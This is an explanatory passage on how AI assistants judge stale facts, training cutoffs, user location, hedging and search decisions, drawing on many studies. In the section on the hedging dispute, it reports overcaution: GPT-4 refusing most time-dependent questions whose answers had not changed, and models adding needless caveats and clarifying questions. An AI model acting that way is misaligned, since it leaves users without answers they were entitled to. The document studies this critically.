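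The most plausible explanation is that the probe measures how likely a fact is to change. That would make it useful for forecasting, but it would not detect whether the fact had changed. If two coaches' jobs looked equally insecure at the cutoff and only one coach later lost the job, the probe could not distinguish the two cases.

It is an open question whether any of this carries over to shops and tickets. When the researchers trained the probe on the original four kinds of fact and tested it on 14 new ones, its average AUROC was 0.785, but none of the 14 concerned opening hours or prices. The probe did worst on facts with few dated mentions in the training text, and a small café probably has few. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The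 researchers leave larger models to future work.

### Knowing today's date and the cutoff

Even a perfect estimate of how often a fact changes is of little use if the assistant doesn't know how old its information is. To calculate that age, it needs today's date and the date of the information, for which its training cutoff is a rough substitute.

Training can't supply today's date. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo 2 assistants what year it was without giving them the date, both answered 2023, the year their training data ended. An assistant that relied on such an answer would calculate a gap of about zero between the end of its training data and today, and would leave its confidence of 0.9 uncorrected.

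Many developers supply the date automatically. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that software shipped with recent models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI writes a date, almost always today's, into hidden text before the user's message. For Llama 3.2, that text also gives the training cutoff as December 2023, so the model has both dates it needs.

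Giving a model the date does not fully solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model to use a year given in its instructions, then tested it on all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the right year 94.6% of the time when asked for the current year. They also tested which year the model treated as the present when choosing verb tenses, for example whether it continued "In 2030 there" with "was" or "will". That year matched the instructions only 1.7% of the time. Among newer models, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, but its verb tenses matched in only 53% of cases. Gemma 3 27B stated the right year 30% of the time, and its verb tenses matched in 26% of cases.

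Most of those years were far from the present, and choosing a verb tense is a different task from judging whether a timetable is old. Even so, a model that states the right date may write as if its training data were current.

Models also give the wrong dates for their own cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the answers became sharply worse. For five models released in 2024 and 2025, the table compares those dates with the cutoffs that the developers and the models themselves reported.

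| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Sharp drops in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |

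The last three models all gave cutoffs that were too early. September 2021 is the cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, so gpt-oss-120b may have learned the date from text about that model or text generated by it.

Such an error can greatly change the corrected confidence. Suppose someone asks gpt-oss-120b in January 2026 about a fact with an average duration of five years, and the model starts with a confidence of 0.9. The corrected confidence is 0.67 if the gap is counted from the developer's date (18 months), but 0.38 if it is counted from the model's own date (52 months). The lower figure would probably lead to needless warnings and look-ups. If the assistant instead mistakes the cutoff for today's date, it has no reason to warn or check.

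A single cutoff date may also oversimplify what a model has learned. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops reflect separate stages of training. But scores for models from nine developers drop within the same two weeks of February 2023, which points instead to a change in the test questions or in the web text the models were all trained on. If the web text is the cause, these models are less accurate about the last year or two before their cutoffs than about earlier years, and an assistant that assumes its knowledge gap starts at the official cutoff will often be too confident.

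## When the answer depends on where the user is

An assistant can't answer "Is the pharmacy open on Monday?" until it knows which pharmacy the user means, even if it knows the current hours of every pharmacy in the world. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, call this prompt ambiguity and distinguish it from model uncertainty, where the model lacks the fact itself. As with the unnamed ropeway, a search can't show which place the user means.

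One way to tell the two apart is to ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its answers. In tests on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, answers to ambiguous questions tended to form two or more clusters, while answers to questions about a car that doesn't exist scattered widely. This method fails if the model has a strong default. If it always assumes the user is American, for example, its answers will match and the question will look unambiguous.

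People often miss this kind of ambiguity too. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) points out that people normally take a question to be about the present time and place. A neighbour who hears "the pharmacy" thinks of the local one, but an assistant may not know where the user is.

### What a place changes

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Branch | A chain's city-centre branch may open on Mondays while its suburban branch is closed |
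| Time zone | At 20:30 in New York it is 17:30 in Los Angeles, which matters for "is it open now?" |
| Public holidays | The first Monday in September is a holiday in the United States and a working day in Britain |
| Currency | A price of "$20" means different amounts in Canada and the United States |
| Tax | British shops usually include VAT in the price on the shelf, while American shops usually add sales tax at the till |
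| Delivery area | A pharmacy may deliver to one street and not to the next |
| Law | A medicine on open sale in one country may need a prescription in another |
| Shared names | Target in Australia and Target in the United States are unrelated chains |

An assistant needs only the country to answer most questions about law or currency, but it may need the user's street to answer one about delivery. It may need both the branch and the local holiday calendar to answer the pharmacy question.

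### Four ways to respond

Suppose a pharmacy chain's Leeds branch is open on Mondays but its York branch is not. The assistant thinks the user is probably in Leeds.

| Response | Sample reply | What happens if the user is in York |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Do you mean the Leeds branch or the York one?" | The user gets the right answer one turn later |
| Infer the place and say so | "The Leeds branch is open on Monday." | The user can notice the mistake and correct it |
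| Answer by cases | "Leeds is open on Monday. York is closed." | The user gets the right answer at once |
| Answer for a default place in silence | "Yes, it's open on Monday." | The user makes a wasted trip |

An assistant should ask where the user is when the expected loss from answering for the wrong place, q × L, is greater than c, the burden of another turn. Here q is the probability that the user's place has a different answer from the one the assistant would give, and L is the loss from a wrong answer.

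Suppose the user is 70% likely to be in Leeds and 30% likely to be in York, a wasted trip takes 40 minutes, and asking where they are takes half a minute. If the assistant assumes Leeds without saying so, the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, so asking is better. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 1.25%. If both branches open on Mondays, that chance is zero and there is no reason to ask. If a wrong answer would waste only a minute, the expected loss is 18 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to ask, so the assistant should just answer.

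This rule compares asking only with silently assuming a location, and the other two responses can be better than either. Answering for both cities might add five seconds of reading, and it misinforms nobody. That is better than asking when there are two possible answers, but not when there are fifty.

Naming Leeds in the reply takes no extra time if the user is there. If every York user notices and corrects the mistake, the expected delay is 0.3 × 30 = 9 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for asking. But a York user who overlooks the name makes the wasted trip. With these figures, naming the place is better than asking only if fewer than about 3% of York users overlook it. The rate might be that low with a one-line reply, but probably not with a long one.

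### SituatedQA's geographic questions

Zhang and Choi were among the first to study this problem. Existing collections contained few questions whose answers depended on an unstated place, because annotators had often rejected them as ambiguous. The researchers therefore took real search questions that named a place, removed the name, and had crowdworkers supply answers for different places. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria.

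The researchers tested two kinds of system on 505 question-place combinations. When the question didn't name the place, a system that searched Wikipedia gave the right answer for the intended place only 6.1% of the time. 22.6% of its answers were right for at least one of the places the crowdworkers had covered, so most of those were right only for a place other than the intended one. Adding a phrase such as "in Nigeria" to the question raised accuracy for the intended place to 25.0%. These scores look low partly because the scoring required an exact match, and the researchers themselves scored only 34% on a sample.

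The second system answered from memory. With the place added, it got 19.2% right for common places and 9.2% for rare ones, while the system that searched got 27.5% and 22.1%. Searching therefore helped more with places that rarely appeared in the data.

Zhang and Choi conclude that both systems tended to assume the United States or India when the question didn't name a place. The evidence for the United States is fairly good. Without the place name, the searching system answered 23.8% of the American questions correctly, but only 2.9% of those about rare places. The evidence for India is weaker because it rests on two correct answers out of 20.

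### What newer models assume

Newer models have far more information about most countries, but they still often assume a location when the user hasn't given one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions that didn't name a country, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", in 12 languages. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, though it was correct for only 26% of the combinations of question and country.

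That comparison overstates how often a user would be misled. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, thus answering by cases. The American answer helps a Korean speaker in Los Angeles, though it may be clutter for one in Seoul. In another 6.5%, the model gave only the American answer, which is much worse. Among countries that share a language, models also favoured the more populous ones, so English answers fitted the United States more often than Australia, New Zealand or South Africa.

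About 18% of responses contained none of the answers the researchers were looking for, ranging from 5% to 51% across models. This figure combines refusals, vague replies and off-topic ones, so it doesn't show how often models asked where the user was. The rate can also vary within one model. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave no answer to between 4% and 64% of questions without context, depending on the subject.

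A developer's instructions can make silent defaults more common. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models prompts on 60 legal and administrative topics in English and Chinese, again without naming a country. With no added instructions, the four American models covered only the United States in 29% of their replies to the English prompts. Most of their other replies compared several countries or stayed general. Telling the models to answer "directly and concisely" barely changed the 29% share, but telling them to give only one answer raised it to 70%.

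Under that last instruction, the seven models together assumed the United States in 74.5% of English replies and China in 53.3% of Chinese replies. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could easily get the wrong country's rules in either language. The prompts were bare phrases, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", and the instruction discouraged comparisons, so the 74.5% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get such answers. It is still a warning for designers of voice assistants that must reply with a single fact.

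Telling the assistant which country the user is in solves most of this problem. In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions such as which mobile carriers are reliable. The replies fitted the user's country 9.8% of the time when the models had no information about the user, 82.6% when they had only past conversations that hinted at the country, and 99.7% when the country was stated. In one case, a user who had talked about volunteering in Canada asked for the best law school "in the country", and GPT-5.4 suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

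The researchers checked whether each reply was tailored to one country, so a reply asking where the user was would have counted as a miss. But that probably explains little of the 9.8%, because they report that most replies assumed a Western country.

### Asking too little and asking too much

The loss from a wrong guess is larger when an assistant spends a long time on its answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the place, period or population from questions given to three research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

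In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that had noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the more serious gaps, which would bias the comparison against stated assumptions. The scores also did not count the benefit of letting the user spot the mistake. But correcting a report may mean running the whole task again, so an agent has more reason to ask first than an assistant answering in one line.

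Other models ask about place when it doesn't matter. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 518 queries based on searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, removed details from them, and let models ask up to three questions before searching. A simulated user could answer only from the original query. Many models kept asking about the region when the original query didn't specify one, so the answers gave them no new information.

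A real user could at least have named a region. But if the original query didn't depend on one, asking for it fails the first part of the rule, that the answer must differ between the likely places. Even so, every model's results improved when it could ask one question instead of none.

### Searching once the place is known

A local question can be hard even when the assistant knows which place it concerns. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks built from real requests to a large Chinese platform for local services. Each task names its city and involves several linked steps, such as comparing businesses and fitting visits into a schedule. Models could search the web and a database of 1.35 million profiles of restaurants, shops, hotels, healthcare providers and other businesses in nine cities.

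The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 35.6% of the tasks right. It got 27.0% with only the business database and 9.8% with no tools. The researchers scored the no-tools condition differently because they had disguised the businesses' names and addresses. Across three models, adding web search to the database raised correctness by an average of 8.9 percentage points but slightly lowered the score for keeping to the retrieved evidence.

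The researchers examined 580 of DeepSeek's failures. They attributed 38.6% to poor decisions about when and how often to use the search tools, 30.9% to a lack of planning, 18.8% to irrelevant material in long search results, and 11.7% to searches that left out part of the request. Accuracy peaked when the model could take up to five rounds of searching and fell when it could take more.

These tasks are much harder than finding one pharmacy's hours, and the models tested are well behind the best of late 2026. The researchers fixed the dates in the questions, so the results don't show whether a model would notice that a business had changed its hours. The results do show that an assistant can have the right city and good sources and still recommend the wrong business.

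### Annoyance and privacy

An assistant's questions can annoy users, especially when it asks too many. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test GPT-5.4 on many kinds of ambiguous questions. The table gives averages per conversation for one set of general-knowledge questions.

| Instruction to the model | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns |
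|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Ask whenever the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 |
| Prompt tuned to avoid both faults | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 |

The tuned prompt avoided nearly all the extra length and repetition, but it achieved only about a quarter of the reduction in wrong assumptions. The study used simulated users, who don't get annoyed, so it can't show which version people would prefer.

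Questions about place should burden users less than most questions do. Users nearly always know which place they mean, and one reply can serve for the rest of the conversation. Wang and Suresh worry that frequent questions will burden newcomers who don't know a country's official terms, but newcomers can answer "Which country are you in?" without knowing those terms. An assistant can also avoid asking by covering two or three cases in its answer.

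Using the device's location would save the user a turn, but it reduces privacy, because a record of someone's movements can reveal where they live, work and see a doctor. Some services already combine such data. One task in *LocalGPT* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is to predict which business a user wants from a vague search, the user's profile, and the time and place.

Most questions need much less than a precise location. The *LUCid* results suggest that a country is often enough, and a user can type the name of a town without sharing coordinates. An assistant can wait to ask permission for precise location until a request needs it, such as "find the nearest open pharmacy". Guessing the location from old conversations also has a drawback, since users may not expect an assistant to work out where they live from passing remarks.

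Device location can also point to the wrong place. Someone in London who is planning a trip to Miyajima needs the ropeway's hours in Japanese time and the Japanese holiday calendar. Even when it has permission to use the phone's location, the assistant should name the place its answer assumes so that the user can correct it.

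## How to word a warning that an answer may be out of date

An assistant may know which ropeway the user means but have only an old timetable. If it gives a time anyway, it should word the answer so that the user can judge how much to rely on it. The table compares seven ways of doing that.

| Hedge | Sample wording | Likelihood of error | Reason for doubt | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "16:30. AI can make mistakes." | Nothing specific to this answer | None | None |
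| Expression of doubt | "I'm not sure, but I think it's 16:30." | Higher than usual | None | None |
| Stated probability | "16:30, with about 70% confidence." | About 30%, if the model is well calibrated | None | None |
| Range | "Somewhere between 16:30 and 17:30." | The likely size of an error, but not its probability | None | Implied: be there by 16:30 |
| Dated answer | "In July 2026 it was 16:30." | Depends on how often the hours change | The answer may be old | Implied: look for newer hours |
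| Named source with its date | "The operator's website gave 16:30 in July 2026." | Depends on the source as well as its age | The answer may be old | Shows where to look |
| Cause and remedy | "It was 16:30 in July 2026, but the hours change and the ropeway stops in strong wind. Check the operator's website before you go up." | A real risk, without a figure | Stated | Stated |

The general disclaimer is the least useful, because it would be just as true under an answer about the boiling point of water. "I'm not sure" is specific to this answer, but it leaves the user guessing why the assistant is unsure. The assistant may never have learned the timetable, or may not know which mountain the user means. Prabhudesai and colleagues also describe a third cause, outcome variability, which is unpredictability in the world itself, such as wind on the mountain.

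A range suits the ropeway because arriving too late is much worse than arriving too early. A walker who arrives at 17:30 for a 16:30 departure has to walk down in the dark, while one who arrives an hour early only has to wait.

A date helps only if the user knows roughly how quickly such facts change, since a year-old museum address is probably fine but a year-old petrol price is useless. If the warning also names the source, the user can notice a weak one, such as a tourism listing that differs from the operator's page.

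When an assistant answers from memory, it often can't give a date or source for the information. It can still give its training cutoff as the latest possible date, for example by saying "my information is from January 2026 at the latest". The developer should supply the cutoff date, since models often misstate their own.

### Why a warning on every answer doesn't help

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 20 of them are wrong. The table shows what a user can learn from a hedge under three policies.

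| Policy | Wrong among hedged answers | Wrong among unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge all 100 | 20 of 100 (20%) | No unhedged answers |
| Hedge 25 at random | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Hedge 25 doubtful answers | 15 of 25 (60%) | 5 of 75 (about 7%) |

Under the first two policies, a user who already knows that the assistant is wrong a fifth of the time learns nothing more from a hedge. Under the third, a hedged answer is nine times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one, so the user knows which answers to check.

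The third policy depends on the assistant's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In this example, the assistant hedges 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones, an AUROC of 0.81. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published scores for models' confidence cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, so the example is somewhat optimistic but achievable.

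Stale answers are harder to flag, because a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed. An assistant that hedged only when it was unsure would miss many of them, so it also needs to consider how often the fact changes and how old its information is.

Even with a reasonable signal, getting a low error rate means losing many correct answers. In the same paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its valid answers to get down to 5%. An assistant could hedge answers instead of discarding them, but it would have to hedge more than 60 out of 100 to bring the error rate among the rest down to 5%, and most of the hedged answers would be right.

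### How readers respond to hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people to answer difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that used no hedges, first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…").

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. According to an exploratory analysis, they did better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that first-person wording is better, because the difference between the two kinds of hedge could be due to chance.

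The researchers added hedges to replies at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether a particular reply was wrong. The hedges still helped, perhaps because doubt made people think harder or open the sources linked in the replies. This qualifies the arithmetic above, because even a badly targeted warning can do some good if readers notice it and have another source to check, at least in a short experiment where they haven't already seen it hundreds of times.

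The exact wording of a warning strongly affects whether readers rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that readers relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% with "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. "I'm pretty sure it's" scored 52% but may not be weaker than "I'm fairly sure it's". The gap between 4% and 68%, however, is far too large to be chance, so most readers are unlikely to rely on an answer that opens with "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

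Without phrases that signal uncertainty, readers have little to help them judge whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States judged how likely answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's explanations but not its internal confidence. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, readers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

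The researchers then varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers trusted "I am somewhat sure" more than "I am not sure", and "I am sure" most of all. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. A reply that gives an old closing time along with details about the cable cars and the view may therefore make the time seem more reliable than it is.

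The researchers tested the effect of matching wording to confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. In those cases, readers' trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at spotting wrong answers. But on the multiple-choice questions, where readers also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

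A walker is better placed than those readers, because the operator publishes the current hours. The result is a good reason for the warning to say where the hours are posted, so that the walker can find the right time. Someone told only that 16:30 may be wrong could replace it with a worse guess.

A confident wrong answer can also make people less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice almost stopped declining to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. The effect appeared even when the advice was displayed without anyone asking for it.

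The advice in the experiments was always wrong, so the results show how much harm bad advice can do, but not the average effect of AI advice. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. A walker who risks descending in the dark might likewise be more careful than someone looking for a café, but it would be unwise to count on that, especially if the user doesn't know that the hours change.

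### Whether people check

Lower trust is useful only if it changes what people do. Many assistants display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, and some ask users to check important information. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, and concludes that users can't realistically check everything. A standing notice leaves users to choose which claims to check, which they do badly.

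Researchers also need to measure whether people check an answer separately from whether they trust it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes this distinction in its table of earlier studies. One of those studies tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on medical students, but it measured whether they took the diagnostic advice, not whether they looked anything up. This matters because a student who rejects advice without checking it may be rejecting a correct diagnosis.

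Naming a source makes an answer easier to check, and the assistant can also choose how much of the source to show. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the full source text, a retrieved passage and a model's explanation as aids to judging an AI's answer. It found preliminary evidence that misplaced reliance was worse when the information was complex. A closing time is simple, so one line from the operator's page may be enough if it includes any note about the last ride.

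The studies by Kim et al. and Steyvers et al. tested expressions of doubt, not dates, so the case for dated answers rests mostly on reasoning. A date is specific to the answer, and users can combine it with what they know about the place. A direct test would give people the same years-old closing time with "I'm not sure", with "as of March 2013" or with no hedge, and count how many in each group looked up the current hours before setting out.

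### Whether models' wording matches their confidence

A hedge is only as good as the judgement behind it, and models don't always express that judgement accurately. Kim and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which models regularly used phrases such as "Obviously…" and "I'm not sure, but…" with little relation to how often they were right. When another team prompted GPT-3 to express its certainty in words, its most confident phrases were especially unreliable.

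Steyvers and colleagues found similar results for somewhat later models. Readers were poor judges of the usual explanations, but probably not because of inattention, since they responded strongly when the researchers added expressions of doubt. The models' ordinary wording conveyed little of the useful information they had about their own reliability.

Models may also express too few levels of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* found "I'm not sure" 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times in the chat models' replies it examined. Readers treated the two phrases almost alike. When "maybe it's" followed, they relied on the answer 4% and 8% of the time, respectively. An answer with a two-in-three chance of being right needs a moderately confident phrase, such as "I'm fairly sure".

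Researchers need to know how confident each phrase sounds to people before they can test wording systematically. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a language model wrote 50 versions of the same answer to each question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to complete uncertainty. People rated the expressions, and the researchers used the dataset to measure how confident different models sounded.

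For time-sensitive facts, though, the wording should match the assistant's internal confidence after it has been corrected for age. In the earlier example, that correction lowered a confidence of 0.9 to 0.67, so "I'm sure" would mislead the user even though it matched the original figure.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

The section on expressing uncertainty in OpenAI's Model Spec (27 October 2025 version) lists outdated information as a cause of uncertainty, due either to the model's cutoff or to "rapidly changing circumstances". Its rule of thumb is that the assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The assistant should be more explicit when it is less certain or when a wrong answer could do more harm.

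The Spec advises against percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, and recommends ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". Research reviewed by Kim and colleagues gives this some support, since it found that even experts often misread numerical expressions of uncertainty. For uncertain quantities, the Spec recommends round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges. It also suggests the hedge "If my information is up to date". That phrase gives the reason for doubt, but users who don't know how old the information is can't tell how seriously to take the warning.

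In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The Spec rejects a reply that it is "currently 6,109,644", according to the 2022 census, because the model's knowledge is probably out of date. In the approved reply, the assistant searches the web and gives an estimate of "approximately 6,972,807" as of 8 January 2025, citing Worldometer and the United Nations data behind it.

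This is a good example of a dated answer with a named source, but age is probably not the main problem with the rejected one. The second figure is 14% higher than the first, which is too much for about two years of population growth. The census and the United Nations estimate must differ for other reasons, and a user would notice the gap only by seeing both figures. The approved reply also gives seven digits after "approximately", despite the Spec's own advice to round.

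The Spec treats stating an assumption as a way to avoid needless questions. The assistant should first try to fill gaps from context or by searching. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the approved reply covers Rochester, New York, and offers to help if the user meant another Rochester. Asking which Rochester the user means is a violation. But if a user asks "Who's on the roster of the giants?", the approved reply asks which team they mean, unless the assistant already knows that they support the San Francisco Giants. It may then give the roster "As of August 2023". Without that knowledge, the same reply is a violation, because the date doesn't correct a wrong guess about the team.

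The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. To choose between them, an assistant needs to know how much better or worse each one is. The values below are invented, and errors about the ropeway count five times as much as errors about a café.

| Outcome | Café | Ropeway |
|---|---|---|
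| Confident right answer | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged right answer | 8 | 8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −5 | −25 |
| Confident wrong answer | −20 | −100 |

If p is the probability that the answer is right, a plain answer about the café is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average and a hedged one is worth 8p − 5(1 − p). The assistant should therefore hedge when p is between about 38% and 88%, give no answer when p is lower, and give a plain answer when it is higher. For the ropeway, the range for hedging is about 76% to 97%.

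At the corrected confidence of 0.67, the assistant should hedge its answer about the café and not give a time for the ropeway from memory. It could refer the user to the operator instead, or look up the hours if that takes little enough effort. If it used the uncorrected 0.9, it would give a plain answer about the café and a hedged one about the ropeway, both more confident than the facts justify.

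All of this is a guideline, which users and developers can override, even implicitly. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The company has revised the document twice since, and in its August 2026 release notes it mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises.

### The dispute over hedging

The argument for more hedging is that confident wrong answers do the most damage, and users don't reliably question them on their own. Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Marcoccia and colleagues support this.

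The case against hedging is that most hedged answers may be right, as in the example with more than 60 hedges, and each hedge makes a right answer less useful. GPT-4 showed an extreme form of this problem when it refused to answer most time-dependent questions, even when the answers hadn't changed. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had updated its chat model GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user complaints, reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing." The mention of "overly declarative phrasing" suggests that OpenAI wanted fewer empty warnings without making the model sound more certain about everything.

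Frequent warnings may also lose their effect. If nobody reads a hedge, a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a confident one, and hedging loses the advantage calculated above. People will probably stop reading a sentence they see under every reply, but testing this would mean following users for weeks or months. Steyvers and colleagues found strong reactions to hedges over 40 questions, a much shorter exposure than a daily user gets.

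The two sides disagree less about hedging time-sensitive facts than facts in general, because the assistant can choose which answers to hedge based on how often the facts change.

People outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether its update removed the right caveats. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also served as the grader. The test has fewer than three prompts per point on average, too few to measure a single behaviour such as hedging, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The two-point rise from GPT-5 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant could reflect better-placed warnings, but it could also reflect gains elsewhere that outweighed the loss of some useful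 warnings.

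## When to look an answer up

A look-up can replace a doubtful answer with a better one, but it takes time and money, and the answer it finds can be wrong too. Whether it is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the remembered answer is right today, which is the model's confidence after correction for age
- q, the chance that the looked-up answer is right
- L, the loss to the user from acting on a wrong answer
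- k, the cost of searching

If the assistant answers from memory, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it searches, the expected loss is (1 − q)L + k. Searching is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

(q − p)L > k

Suppose the assistant remembers the time of the last ropeway with a corrected confidence of 0.43, as in the earlier example of a fact that lasts two years on average. Let q be 0.95, and measure losses in minutes of the user's time. A search takes 0.05 minutes, or three seconds. A walker who misses the last ride loses about 100 minutes, so searching saves (0.95 − 0.43) × 100 = 52 minutes on average, and the assistant should search. Someone at home who is just curious might lose only the equivalent of 0.05 minutes from a wrong answer. Searching then saves 0.026 minutes, which is less than the search takes, so the assistant should answer from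 memory and give the date of its information.

Three seconds is an optimistic estimate for a search. In a 2026 test by Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra took an average of 12 seconds to answer news questions with its built-in search (*You.com vs built-in web search*). If all 12 seconds count as time lost to searching, the loss at which a search becomes worthwhile rises from about 6 seconds to about 23, but the answer for the ropeway doesn't change.

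A fixed confidence threshold works badly because the right threshold varies by question. Under the rule, an assistant should search when p is below q − k/L, which is 0.9495 for the ropeway and below zero for idle curiosity. For almost anything that matters to the user, k/L is tiny, so the threshold is close to q. If p is higher than q, as it probably is for the boiling point of water, searching makes the answer worse on average even if k is zero.

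The general name for this kind of comparison is *value of information*, which *ToolGate* (2026) traces to work by Howard in 1966. The paper also notes that in a single run, an agent can't observe both what happens with the search and what would have happened without it. Developers therefore have to estimate p and q by testing the same questions with and without search.

### When the user has to do the checking

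A hedge leaves the checking to the user, who may not do it. Let c be the user's cost of checking and r the share of users who check. If their checks are as reliable as the assistant's, the expected loss from a hedged answer is:

r × [(1 − q)L + c] + (1 − r) × (1 − p)L

The table uses the same p, q and k as before and assumes that checking takes the user two minutes. If the closing time given for the café is wrong, the user wastes a ten-minute walk.

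| Response | Ropeway (L = 100) | Café (L = 10) | Idle curiosity (L = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer, nobody checks | 57 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| Hedge, half of users check | 32 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Hedge, all users check | 7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Look-up by the assistant | 5.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Even if every user checks a hedged answer, it is better for the assistant to look the answer up in all three cases, because it can find the same page faster than the user. The exception is a user with a better source, such as a walker standing in front of the ropeway's noticeboard, who can check in seconds and will almost certainly get the right time.

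Users should spend two minutes checking an answer only if a wrong one would waste more than about four minutes of their time. A three-second search by the assistant is worthwhile if a wrong answer would waste more than six seconds. When the likely waste is between six seconds and four minutes, sensible users will ignore a hedge, so only a look-up by the assistant will help them.

When the assistant has no search tool, c replaces k. The assistant should refer the user to a live source if (q − p)L is greater than c, as it is for both the ropeway and the café. Otherwise, it should give a dated answer. It can also include the old time in a referral, which helps a walker with no phone signal on the summit, but some users will then rely on that time without checking it.

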